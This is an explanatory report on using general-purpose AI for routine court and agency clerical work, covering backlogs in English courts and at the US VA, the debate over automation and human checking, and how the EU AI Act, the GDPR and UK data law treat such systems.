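# Using general-purpose AI for routine administrative work in courts and public agencies, and the human checking it needs

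## Clerical work in courts and agencies and the software proposed for it

Clerical work in a court or public agency is the handling of documents and records that surrounds a decision. Before a judge can try a case or an official can decide a claim, somebody has to receive the papers, see whether any are missing, put the facts into a computer system and tell people where to be and when. Most of this work breaks down into eight steps:

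- Intake: receiving a document and identifying what kind of document it is.
- Completeness check: comparing it with the requirements, and returning it if something is missing.
- Data entry: copying names, dates, amounts and other facts from it into a database.
- Docketing: entering it in the official record of the case.
- Routing: sending the case to the team, office or judge that should deal with it.
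- Prioritisation: deciding which cases in a queue go before others.
- Listing: deciding when, where and before whom a hearing takes place. Courts in the United States call this scheduling or calendaring.
- Notices: telling the people involved what has happened and what they must do next.

Form processing covers the first three, up to the point where the office accepts the document, returns it or routes it onwards.

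Software has done parts of this work for decades. Courts and agencies with long queues are now considering general-purpose AI, and some are already using it. General-purpose AI is a model, usually a large language model, that is trained on broad data rather than built for one task, and that staff direct with written instructions.

### A criminal case

Suppose police in England charge a man with robbery, and he denies it and awaits trial in prison. His case starts in a magistrates' court, as virtually all criminal cases in England and Wales do, and then goes to the Crown Court for trial by judge and jury. Intake happens on Common Platform, the digital case system that His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) developed for both courts. According to HMCTS's March 2025 case study, *Common Platform*, the system creates the case record without manual data entry and passes the documents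 from one court to the other. Docketing happens there too, since HMCTS (2024) describes the platform as the system of court record for both courts. The platform automatically sends results, including any errors in them, to police forces, prisons, probation officers and the Legal Aid Agency.

The completeness check is harder to automate because people leave out information. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, the police or prosecutor should send a summary of the case. By the plea hearing, both sides must also have given the court what it needs to set a priority and a date. Practice is less consistent, and a government-commissioned review proposed a tick box for case management forms left unfinished because advocates were "unable, or unwilling" to supply the information. In the Judiciary of England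 and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), the judges agreed that the form needs improving.

At the plea hearing, a judge assigns the case to one of seven priority tiers, according to how much delay would harm the people involved and the fairness of the trial. Staff record the tier and work from it. The case must then go to a judge with the right experience and, for some offences, a specific authorisation. Transferring it to another court may need a senior judge's approval.

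Listing draws on more information than any other step. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026), staff consider the tier, whether each side is ready, how long the trial should last, interpreters, courtroom security and the custody time limit, which is the date by which the trial of a defendant in prison must normally begin. They publish a first list four weeks before the trial week and a firmer one two weeks before. The final list for each day should appear by 15:30 the day before. If a witness falls ill in the meantime, the whole schedule can be disrupted. Where a judge's decision is missing or unclear, staff must have it "checked and referred rather than guessed at", which matters a good deal once software fills in the fields. Common Platform then generates the notices, orders and warrants.

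### A benefit claim

A claim for disability compensation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) goes through much the same steps, but without a courtroom. The department pays veterans for injuries and illnesses that their service caused or made worse. A veteran submits a form online or on paper, and may already have used AI to prepare it. The War Horse describes a former Marine, Chip, who had never used a computer before he went back to school and who filed his claim with the help of ChatGPT.

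Staff or software identify the form, check that the veteran has signed it and named the conditions, enter the details and add the papers to the veteran's electronic file, which is the agency's counterpart to docketing. The claim then goes to an office with capacity for it, and moves up the queue if the veteran is, for example, homeless or terminally ill. The department sends notices asking for service and medical records, and often arranges a medical examination where a court would schedule a hearing. An official then decides whether service caused the condition and how severe it is, and the department sends a decision letter.

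Clerical errors can affect the two paths differently. In the robbery case, most errors cause delay, and the jury still hears the witnesses. The VA official usually decides from written records, so he or she may never see a medical record filed under the wrong name at intake.

### Two backlogs

Sir Brian Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* put the Crown Court's open caseload at nearly 80,000 in September 2025, with the worst-affected courts listing trials into 2030. The latest official count, in the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), is 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019. During 2025 the court took in 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, so the backlog grew. At the end of that year, 21,002 open cases, about a quarter, had been open for a year or more, according to the Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice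 for all* (2026).

The Crown Court backlog fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023. In *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association welcomed the fall and used it to argue against the government's plan to restrict jury trials. In the next quarter, however, the court again received more cases than it completed, and by the end of June the backlog was larger than at the end of 2025.

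Part of the trouble is clerical, or at least involves clerical work. In 2025 a quarter of the Crown Court's 30,101 trials were ineffective, up from 15% in 2016. An ineffective trial does not go ahead on the day and needs a new date, so staff have to list it and send out notices again. But Leveson puts chronic underfunding first among the causes of the backlog, followed by the growing complexity of criminal cases, and faster paperwork would not solve either problem.

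The VA processed 3.11 million claims in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 every working day, and cut the average time to a decision from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 75.6 in September 2026, according to department figures reported in Higham's *Are Veterans Better or Worse Off After 2 Years of Trump?*. Its backlog fell below 70,000 claims in June 2026. That figure includes only claims that have waited 125 days or more, which made up 11.6% of all pending claims, according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*. If the VA counted every open case, however recent, as the Crown Court does, its backlog would be about 600,000.

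*Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, by the veterans' organisation VFW, attributes the queue's rise to the pandemic, when the VA paused medical examinations, and to the PACT Act, a 2022 law that brought in a wave of claims over toxic exposure. The War Horse reports that AI is one of several means the department has since used to cut the queue, so the fall does not measure AI's effect. An audit in December 2026 found more than 11 million claims in the department's separate billing backlog for Community Care, the treatment veterans get from outside providers (Oliverio, 2026, *VA reports billing backlog of more than 11 million Community Care claims*).

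### Three kinds of software

These systems produce their outputs in quite different ways and fail differently, though people selling or buying them tend to call them all AI.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written. For example, it returns a form if the signature box is empty, and books a routine hearing if a room is free. The same input always gives the same output, and staff can find the condition that produced it. Its weakness is that people must foresee each case. A form with a new layout, or an answer that the applicant wrote in the margin, matches no condition or the wrong one.

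A classifier is a model trained for one task from examples. Suppose clerks have already sorted 50,000 filings into motions, responses and proofs of service. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the clerks' labels as often as possible. The model then computes a score for each category for a new filing, say 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. The office takes the category with the highest score, or sends the filing to a person if no score is high enough. A fixed classifier also gives the same scores each time for the same filing, but if a new type of filing appears next year, the model will score it as one of the old three. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, classes such models as predictive AI and notes the same limit, that they work from past data and perform poorly in situations outside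 it.

General-purpose AI takes instructions in ordinary language. A clerk, or whoever sets up the system, might write, "Give the claimant's name, date of birth and each condition claimed, and write 'missing' where the form lacks one." The model then produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time computing how probable every possible next piece is, given the instruction, the document and what it has produced so far. It can process an unfamiliar form because its training covered an enormous range of documents, in which dates of birth appear under many headings and in many positions. Nobody needs to draw a template or label examples first, which is the main attraction for an agency that receives letters from hundreds of hospitals, each with its own layout.

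The same mechanism makes the output variable. As Ferrari and colleagues explain, these models sample from probabilities, so identical prompts can give different results. If a form has the date 03/04/2026 and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 3 April and 0.2 to 4 March, then over many runs of the same form, about one in five will put 4 March in the database. An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the model always to choose the most probable piece of text, but if the writer meant 4 March, the database will then get the wrong date every time. A reworded instruction or a new version of the model from the supplier can also change the probabilities, even if the form stays the same.

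The strongest models of late 2026 accept scans and photographs as well as text, and they can work as agents. If an office gives such a model a goal and access to its programs, the model can open the file, fill in the fields, draft the letter and start the next case without a person directing each step.

Systems in use often combine these kinds of software. Texas courts use a product that combines AI with robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, to check whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards. They did this because filings came in faster than the clerks could accept them, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*.

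In England, much of the proposed AI is still being trialled or planned. Until recently, courts there planned hearings with paper diaries and disconnected spreadsheets, according to HMCTS's *Scheduling and listing*, and the civil and family courts now have a tool that lists routine hearings automatically. For the Crown Court, Leveson recommended AI tools for listing and automation for managing inboxes. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Preston and Isleworth had begun piloting a tool meant to give listing officers better information on how long cases will take. Such estimates are predictions from past cases, and a model trained only to make them might do as well as a general-purpose one. Ministers have also announced AI assistants for case management, listing and administration, but New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* reported that the technology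 was "yet to be developed". The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* reports that South Korea's courts plan a system to organise case records and, later, to help find addresses for delivering documents.

### Checkers, baselines and silent errors

The criminal justice agencies in England and Wales have agreed that AI must assist human decision-making and not replace it, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales in its July 2026 response. In clerical work, that usually means a human checker, a member of staff who reviews the AI's output and can change it. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Using the Filing Queues* explains that each electronic filing waits in a queue until the clerk's office approves or rejects it, and that the filer can correct and resubmit a rejected filing. If AI proposed the approval or rejection, the clerk who confirmed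 or overruled it would be the human checker. The clerk might not notice a bad proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The human baseline is the accuracy and speed of staff doing the same task without AI. For example, clerks might copy 1,000 dates of birth from handwritten forms at twenty seconds each and get 985 right. If a supplier offers software with 98% accuracy, the office could expect about 20 errors instead of 15, but might save a great deal of time. The office needs the baseline to judge whether the time saved justifies the extra errors.

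A silent error is a wrong or missing output with no sign that anything is wrong. One could affect the custody time limit in the robbery case. The Judiciary of England and Wales requires listing staff to check the record and alert the senior judge at that court if the date is missing or two records disagree about it. But if software misreads 12 October as 12 November and copies the wrong date into the case record, the court diary and the planning tool, the field is filled and the records agree. A listing officer who then sets the trial for 2 November has no reason to alert anyone, and the mistake may surface only when the defendant's lawyer points out that the limit has passed.

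## The case for and against automating this work

Errors such as a misread custody date make people wary of automating clerical work. Two English reviews from early 2026 nevertheless recommend it, with conditions. One is the second part of Leveson's criminal courts review, published on 4 February. The other is the Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026). The Council advises on how people challenge official decisions, and its report covers tribunals, the specialist courts that hear appeals over matters such as benefits and asylum.

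Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* that Leveson would use AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making". In clerical work, for example, it could summarise the first prosecution papers for court staff or help prosecutors notice that a document is missing from a case file. He warns against predictive tools because they may be biased. This warning is hard to apply consistently, because he also wants AI for listing, and the tool on trial at Preston and Isleworth predicts how long cases will take. The tool fits his position only if a judge or listing officer actually decides the date.

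Yates (2026), in *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*, calls the weight Leveson gives to safeguards "somewhat performative". His main example is court interpreting. In Leveson's own sources, AI translation is 80% accurate for Spanish, 57% for Vietnamese and as low as 6% for some other languages, yet Leveson expects that AI may soon surpass human interpreters. Such scores go out of date quickly, so they are a weak argument against using AI later. Yates's other objection will stay relevant longer. Courts have struggled to keep even microphones and speakers working, so he sees little reason to expect them to run something far more complicated well.

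The Administrative Justice Council calls AI the next phase of HMCTS's digital reforms. It wants AI to sort cases, summarise documents and guide people who have no lawyer, but only after a structured assessment, and with human oversight and cleaner data. The Council drew on interviews, focus groups and a call for evidence, but did not interview appellants. Its findings are therefore useful for identifying problems in tribunals, but not for estimating how often they occur.

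### Arguments for automation

The first argument is that delay harms people. Leveson writes that victims are withdrawing from cases to move on with their lives, and that some defendants put off their trials hoping victims will withdraw. Distant trial dates also give guilty defendants less reason to plead guilty early, which creates more work for the courts. The Administrative Justice Council notes that a person appealing against a benefits decision in the tribunals may accept an offer from the department just to avoid the wait. In the immigration tribunal, appellants withdrew 28% of cases in one quarter of 2025, but HMCTS does not systematically record why.

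But speeding up one step does not always bring a hearing closer. Before appealing to the benefits tribunal, people must normally ask the department to reconsider its decision. The online system cannot detect whether they have done so and accepts the appeal anyway. Staff then pass the case to the department, which may send it back to HMCTS or on to another official, so the appellant is no nearer a decision despite the quick intake. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) warns of similar knock-on effects from inaccurate AI outputs in criminal cases. The Ministry of Justice's evaluation of digital reform in the benefits tribunal reached "no firm conclusion" on whether the reform had improved efficiency or speed.

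Supporters also point out that the alternative to software is not a perfect clerk. Staff in the benefits tribunal kept case records in one system and listed hearings in another, so they had to copy data across by hand, often while short of colleagues. In a survey of US state courts, 68% of judges and court professionals had seen staff shortages in the past year, and only 52% felt they had enough time for their work, according to Runyon, in *Courts grapple with AI revolution amid staffing crisis*. Among those working more than 50 hours a week, the figure was about 12%. People in that position will make mistakes, and many offices do not count them. (The survey comes partly from the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, but the shortages are easy to believe.)

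Unless someone has counted the staff's errors, nobody can show that software would make fewer. Some errors also have a simpler fix. If staff make mistakes when copying data between two systems, the agency can connect the systems, as Leveson recommends to reduce rekeying. Using a general-purpose model to read one screen and type into another would be more roundabout and would introduce new errors.

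A third argument concerns consistency. Leveson found no consistent approach to listing across the country, so similar cases can wait for different lengths of time depending on where they are heard. In UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), ministers promise to replace local pen-and-paper listing with a national, data-based process. Law Gazette reports that the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, expects the changes to bring "greater consistency" and free judges from some administration, while leaving them in control of listing.

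Courts can get some of that consistency from written rules, without any AI, and the new practice direction on listing attempts this. But people do not always follow written rules, and the Judiciary of England and Wales reports that compliance with its existing principles for managing criminal cases is "uneven and inconsistent". Software that applied the rules automatically could help, though a rule-based system might apply them more predictably than a general-purpose model. A uniform process may also be wrong for some people. HMCTS built common software for very different courts and tribunals, and the Administrative Justice Council found that a process designed for one group of users can make things harder for another.

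The last argument is that automation would free staff for other work. Tribunal legal officers have statutory powers to take some decisions on a judge's behalf, but the Council found them preparing documents by hand, doing clerical checks and working around faulty systems. It says the backlog of these checks directly delays cases, and it wants AI to take over the routine work. Joseph Zayas, the chief administrative judge of New York's courts, told Runyon's webinar that the aim is to cover vacancies that courts cannot fill, not to avoid hiring.

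The UK's technology department credits a tool called Consult with saving 2,418 staff hours across three public consultations, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The Ministry of Justice says a transcription tool for probation officers could free up the equivalent of 18,750 days a year, but that figure is a projection. An office also has to subtract the hours its staff spend checking the output.

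Managers may also cut staff before automation saves any work. HMCTS cut staff early in its reforms because it expected efficiency gains, but the Council found that the cuts had outpaced what the software could do. The remaining staff then had to run the old and new systems side by side. If an office does the same with AI, nobody will be free for the work that needs judgment, and there may be fewer people to check the AI.

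### Arguments against automation

Critics' first objection is that this work is more than clerical. The Supreme Court of India had more than 93,000 pending cases in March 2026 and is exploring AI to manage its daily list of cases. In Supreme Court Observer's *The Master and the machine*, the advocate Malak Bhatt accepts that software can classify cases by objective markers such as legal deadlines. But he fears that it will push vulnerable people down the queue, because their first filings often lack detailed documents or fit no standard category.

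A tenant without a lawyer might file two handwritten pages to stop an eviction, while a company files a complete, neatly labelled bundle over a contract. A system that favours complete files will put the company's case first. If the tenant is evicted before the hearing, the tenant has largely lost because of the case's place in the queue. Returning a form can have the same effect if the deadline passes before the person can correct it.

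Another advocate, Mahfooz Nazki, replies that the court's listing is already automated, and that AI would only help with the order of cases and leave the Chief Justice's authority intact. This does not really answer Bhatt, who worries about the order. A better reply is that a person sorting files by hand may also favour the tidy ones, and that an office can choose which steps to automate. For instance, it could let AI accept a complete form but require a person to approve sending any form back.

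Software can also repeat one fault across thousands of cases. A tired clerk may accept one premature benefits appeal, whereas the online system accepts all of them. At the VA's volume of claims, a fault that affected one in 200 would affect about 15,500 people a year. Clerks who made the same number of errors would make different ones, and a colleague at a later step might notice one that looked unusual.

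Supporters can answer that when software repeats the same mistake, the office can often correct every instance together. Once somebody discovers that the software misreads a certain hospital's date format, for example, the office can search for every form from that hospital and fix them all. It can't trace the separate mistakes of a hundred clerks this way. I take this reply seriously, but it assumes that somebody discovers the software's mistake.

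People may also be unable to find out why they waited for a hearing, or to challenge the delay. India has not publicly announced any formal framework for using AI to schedule cases. Bhatt wants litigants to be able to ask a named authority for an urgent hearing and receive recorded reasons for its decision. Without that, he says, the biggest risk is "the erosion of accountable discretion".

Queues run without AI are not very transparent either. Lawyers have long called the Indian court's registry a black hole, and people who appeal to England's benefits tribunal cannot see the queue for hearings. A rule-based system could improve on this by recording which rule determined each case's position. A general-purpose model is less suitable because the explanation it generates for a ranking may not match what produced it. If the system is transparent, Nazki expects lawyers to learn which keywords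 and layouts move a petition up the list and to draft accordingly, which would favour people who can afford such lawyers. He still thinks transparency should be central to the design.

The strongest objection to Leveson's position is that people stop checking outputs and simply approve them. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". An office could easily drift from the first to the second. If 98 of every 100 outputs are right, a checker who approves everything will be right 98 times and finish early, and a manager who counts only completed cases will rate that checker highly.

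S. Muralidhar, a retired Indian chief justice, compares checking AI output to rereading a typed document before signing it. But checking several hundred records filled in by another person or by AI is harder than rereading one's own letter. Supporters have a stronger argument that supervisors can also approve a clerk's work without checking it properly, and that an office can test whether its checkers catch errors.

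The Law Society, which represents solicitors, takes a middle position. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the plan to try AI assistants in the Crown Court but wants the pilot thoroughly evaluated and the results published, Law Gazette reports. Leveson also asks for evaluation from the outset against a clear baseline. Publication matters because a ministry that has announced a tool has reason to stress the hours it saves, and outsiders can't weigh those hours against the tool's errors unless the errors are made public.

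### Whether faster paperwork shortens the queue

In July 2026 the Lady Chief Justice agreed with Leveson that sustained underinvestment was the most significant cause of the criminal courts' problems. Leveson cites an estimate that the Ministry of Justice's day-to-day spending in 2025/26 would be 14% lower in real terms than in 2007/08. He also describes shortages of lawyers and staff and a £1.3 billion backlog of building repairs.

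Faster paperwork may not make up for that. Suppose staff can prepare 110 cases a week and judges can hear 100. The queue for a courtroom then grows by ten a week. If AI lets staff prepare 150, the queue grows by 50 a week, because judges still hear only 100. The extra cases wait for a courtroom instead of for paperwork, and nobody gets a verdict sooner.

The result changes if poor preparation wastes hearings. Leveson blames some of the Crown Court's ineffective trials on courts that list more cases than they can hear. If better listing saved five of the 100 weekly slots in the example, the judges would hear five more cases a week without new courtrooms. Clerical automation would also help directly where clerical checks hold cases up, as the Administrative Justice Council says they do in tribunals. Leveson says the courts need money, structural reform and efficiency together, and that efficiency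 would help persuade the Treasury that the money is not being wasted.

Even a large gain in output may not keep up with new cases. The immigration tribunal completed 14,000 appeals in the last quarter of 2025, 33% more than a year earlier, according to figures from EIN, an immigration law information service. New appeals rose by 48% to 32,000, and the open caseload reached 139,000. If the tribunal had completed twice as many appeals that quarter, it would still have fallen 4,000 short of the number of new ones.

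### Whether AI brings in more claims

If people can write a claim in minutes with ChatGPT, more of them may file one, and the extra claims could take up the time a tribunal saves by using AI. Employment tribunals in Great Britain are the usual example. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that they had a record of about 70,000 open claims from individuals at the end of June 2026. Between April and June they received about 14,000 such claims, 28% more than a year earlier, and completed about 6,100, 6% fewer than a year earlier.

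The official statistics do not measure how much AI has contributed to the rise in employment tribunal claims. Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said that judges saw AI as a possible factor in more complex claims, but called this view anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in numbers, according to EconoTimes. Some headlines nonetheless present AI as the cause, including Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* and Dino's (2026) *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*.

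Other evidence that AI increases the number of claims is also weak. In Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, one in three employers who had seen more disputes named AI-written complaints as a significant cause. But employers are the targets of these complaints, and they cannot know which workers would have complained without AI. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an Irish employment lawyer said only that AI could be contributing to a rise.

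Even if AI caused the entire increase in claims over the year, most of the gap between claims received and claims completed would remain without that increase. A 28% rise to 14,000 implies about 10,900 claims in the same quarter of 2025. If the tribunals had received only that many in the 2026 quarter, they would still have taken in about 4,800 more than they completed, compared with an actual gap of about 7,900.

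There is better evidence that AI makes each case longer to read. Susan Walker, who heads the employment tribunals in Scotland, reported a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers and often written with AI. Guidance in force since 22 June 2026 says that AI-generated submissions are often too long or unfocused in applications for interim relief, a temporary order that can protect a dismissed worker until the full hearing. The guidance lets tribunals limit how much they read. These are observations from judges who see the documents, not counts.

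The argument about debt collection rests on guesses about costs. Companies can already file debt claims in bulk from templates, so AI may change less for them than for a worker who has never written a claim. It might make very small debts worth pursuing, or help debtors file a defence when they would otherwise not respond, and either would add to a court's work. A Los Angeles audit of default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not respond, provides evidence about how well courts check claims but not about how many they receive.

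None of this is a strong reason for a tribunal to avoid using AI, since claimants will use ChatGPT whatever software the tribunal buys. If anything, longer submissions give the tribunal more reason to use AI to help read them. The extra claims may also have merit, as the Work Rights Centre, a charity, says that AI may help workers understand their rights. But a tribunal that promises to cut its backlog with AI should allow for the possibility of more work.

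### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about things an office could measure, such as how many errors staff make now. Supporters assume the number is high, and critics often write as though it were almost zero. An office would also need to know which forms and people the errors affect, because errors concentrated in handwritten forms, or among people without lawyers, do more harm than the same number spread evenly. Audits at the Department of Veterans Affairs offer some evidence from systems in use.

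The two sides also make different assumptions about where cases are delayed. An office can test these assumptions by recording how long each case waits at each step. If most of the wait is for a judge or a courtroom, faster form processing will do little to shorten it, however accurate the processing is.

Leveson's position holds only if staff still catch errors after months of checking output that is nearly always right. It also depends on how many checkers managers keep once they have seen the savings.

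## Where the law requires a person

Leveson's principle that AI should support human decisions and not replace them is a recommendation, but several legal systems have made something like it binding, in two ways. The European Union's AI Act classifies software by its purpose, such as assessing benefit claims, and requires human oversight for the riskier purposes. Data protection law regulates individual decisions about people according to whether a human made them. An office in the EU has to comply with both, and a clerical step that is acceptable under one can be unlawful under the other.

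### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of their duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and three of them matter most for courts and agencies:

- Benefits: AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
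- Migration: AI that helps officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.
- Justice: AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

An office may still use a high-risk system, but the system must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, and people must oversee it.

Much clerical software falls outside these rules. Under recital 12, in the Act's preamble, a purely rule-based system is not AI. The Act therefore does not cover such a system when it returns every unsigned form, though it does cover a general-purpose model doing the same job. Recital 61 also keeps "purely ancillary administrative activities" in courts out of the high-risk category, as long as they do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)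 gives examples such as finding delivery addresses, dispatching documents and checking that someone has paid the court fee.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system whose use is on the Annex III list if the system meets one of four conditions. The two that are more useful for clerical work cover systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" or a task that only prepares for somebody else's assessment. The other two cover improving work that a person has already finished and detecting patterns in past decisions. All four are based on the reasoning that such software does not materially influence the outcome.

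Under the Commission's draft, software loses the exemption if it evaluates documents. It can convert scanned visa documents into text and put them in fixed folders and still be exempt, but labelling a document "useful" or "less useful" counts as evaluation. The draft's examples cover most of the steps in a clerical process.

| What the AI does | Position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Sorts visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Can be exempt |
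| Flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them | Can be exempt |
| Identifies the type of case from a court claim | Exempt |
| Extracts the parties' names and roles for a summons | Normally not high-risk, and otherwise exempt |
| Recommends whether a court claim is admissible | Not exempt, unless the checks are purely technical |
| Directs a benefit application to the right office or official | Not high-risk |
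| Assigns cases to judges by specialism, workload and holidays | Not high-risk |
| Assesses applications for income support and puts them in order of priority | High-risk |
| Flags benefit applications for irregularities or possible fraud | High-risk |

Prioritising benefit claims is high-risk because it affects when people get their money. None of the court examples deals with the order in which cases are heard. A court could argue that this is ancillary administration, but a tenant whose hearing comes after the eviction would have a good reply. (In England the question would look different anyway, because listing is a judicial function there.)

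Some of the exemptions also depend on how staff use the software. The draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But offices buy such software so that their officials can read less, and if officials come to rely on the summary alone, the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

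### Three ways to lose the exemption

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however narrow its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Estimating which applicants are likely to miss an appointment would be profiling, but sorting them by age need not be, since it predicts nothing about them.

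A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module extracts data, a second compares the claim with earlier ones and a third suggests an outcome, the European Commission would assess all three as a single system. The draft explicitly applies this to AI agents that carry out linked actions. This could surprise many offices, because agents are convenient for handling several steps at once. An office that wants the exemption for its completeness check would do better to run that check as a separate tool.

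General-purpose AI raises a further difficulty because suppliers sell it for thousands of purposes at once. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the draft as requiring providers to describe each use so that each can be assessed, and warns that disclaimers will not prevent a high-risk classification. Under Article 25 of the Act, an agency itself becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that was not classified as high-risk. A manager who sets up an ordinary AI office assistant to rank benefit claims may therefore have given the agency the same duties as a company that builds such systems.

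Adding a human checker does not take a system out of the high-risk category. In the Commission's view, human involvement can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but can't change what the system is for. Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can fine them for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

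The guidelines are not binding, and they are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Oversight duties and their dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

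None of this applies yet to the Annex III uses. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A grace period gives systems already on the market more time, and the amendment clarified the period's scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2024 text gave existing systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030.

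The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves those demands in place.

The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff, including those who check AI output, had enough AI literacy. After the amendment, providers and deployers only have to take measures to support its development.

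### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so an office cannot wait until 2027 to consider human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers rule-based software as well as AI. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if legislation authorises it and includes safeguards. A public authority will usually need to rely on legislation. German social security law, for example, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it.

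Having a clerk click "approve" on every output does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people could not have counted on getting an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency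 would not have had to.

Suppose a benefits office buys software that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and its clerks suspend almost every claim above 80. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself may count as the decision, even though a clerk signs each suspension. The Court did not say how heavily staff must rely on a score for this to apply. In SCHUFA, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so the Court did not have to consider an office whose staff depart from the score in, say, one case out of five.

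### The United Kingdom's 2025 law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

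The larger change is that most solely automated decisions with significant effects are now allowed if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas they used to be forbidden unless an exception applied. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to significant decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. A machine alone can take these only with explicit consent, or with a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

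SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, because the ruling came after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account. The wording of the new test seems to support a similar conclusion, since a person who always follows a score is not obviously involved in a meaningful way.

### An incomplete benefit form

Suppose a benefits office receives a form that asks about rent, savings and health. A general-purpose model finds that the savings section is blank and sends the form back with a standard letter. Nobody looks at the form or the letter.

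Under the AI Act, checking a form for missing items is close to the Commission's example of a narrow procedural task, so the provider could probably exempt the system. The exemption depends on the model checking only whether required items are present. If it returned forms because the medical evidence looked weak, it would be evaluating the claim. If it treated a blank section as a sign of possible fraud, the system would be high-risk. The office should also keep the model separate from any agent that then assesses eligibility.

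Under the GDPR, the test is whether returning the form significantly affects the claimant. It probably does not if the claimant can complete the form and keep the original claim date. But if payments start only when the complete form arrives, the claimant could lose several weeks' money. The office would then be taking a significant decision with no human involvement, and would need legislation authorising it to do so. Without that legislation, the return could breach Article 22 even if it is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

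UK law raises much the same question. Under the regulations for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, a claimant who corrects a defective claim within a month, or within a longer period the department considers reasonable, keeps the original claim date. Returning the form to the claimant is therefore unlikely to be a significant decision in itself.

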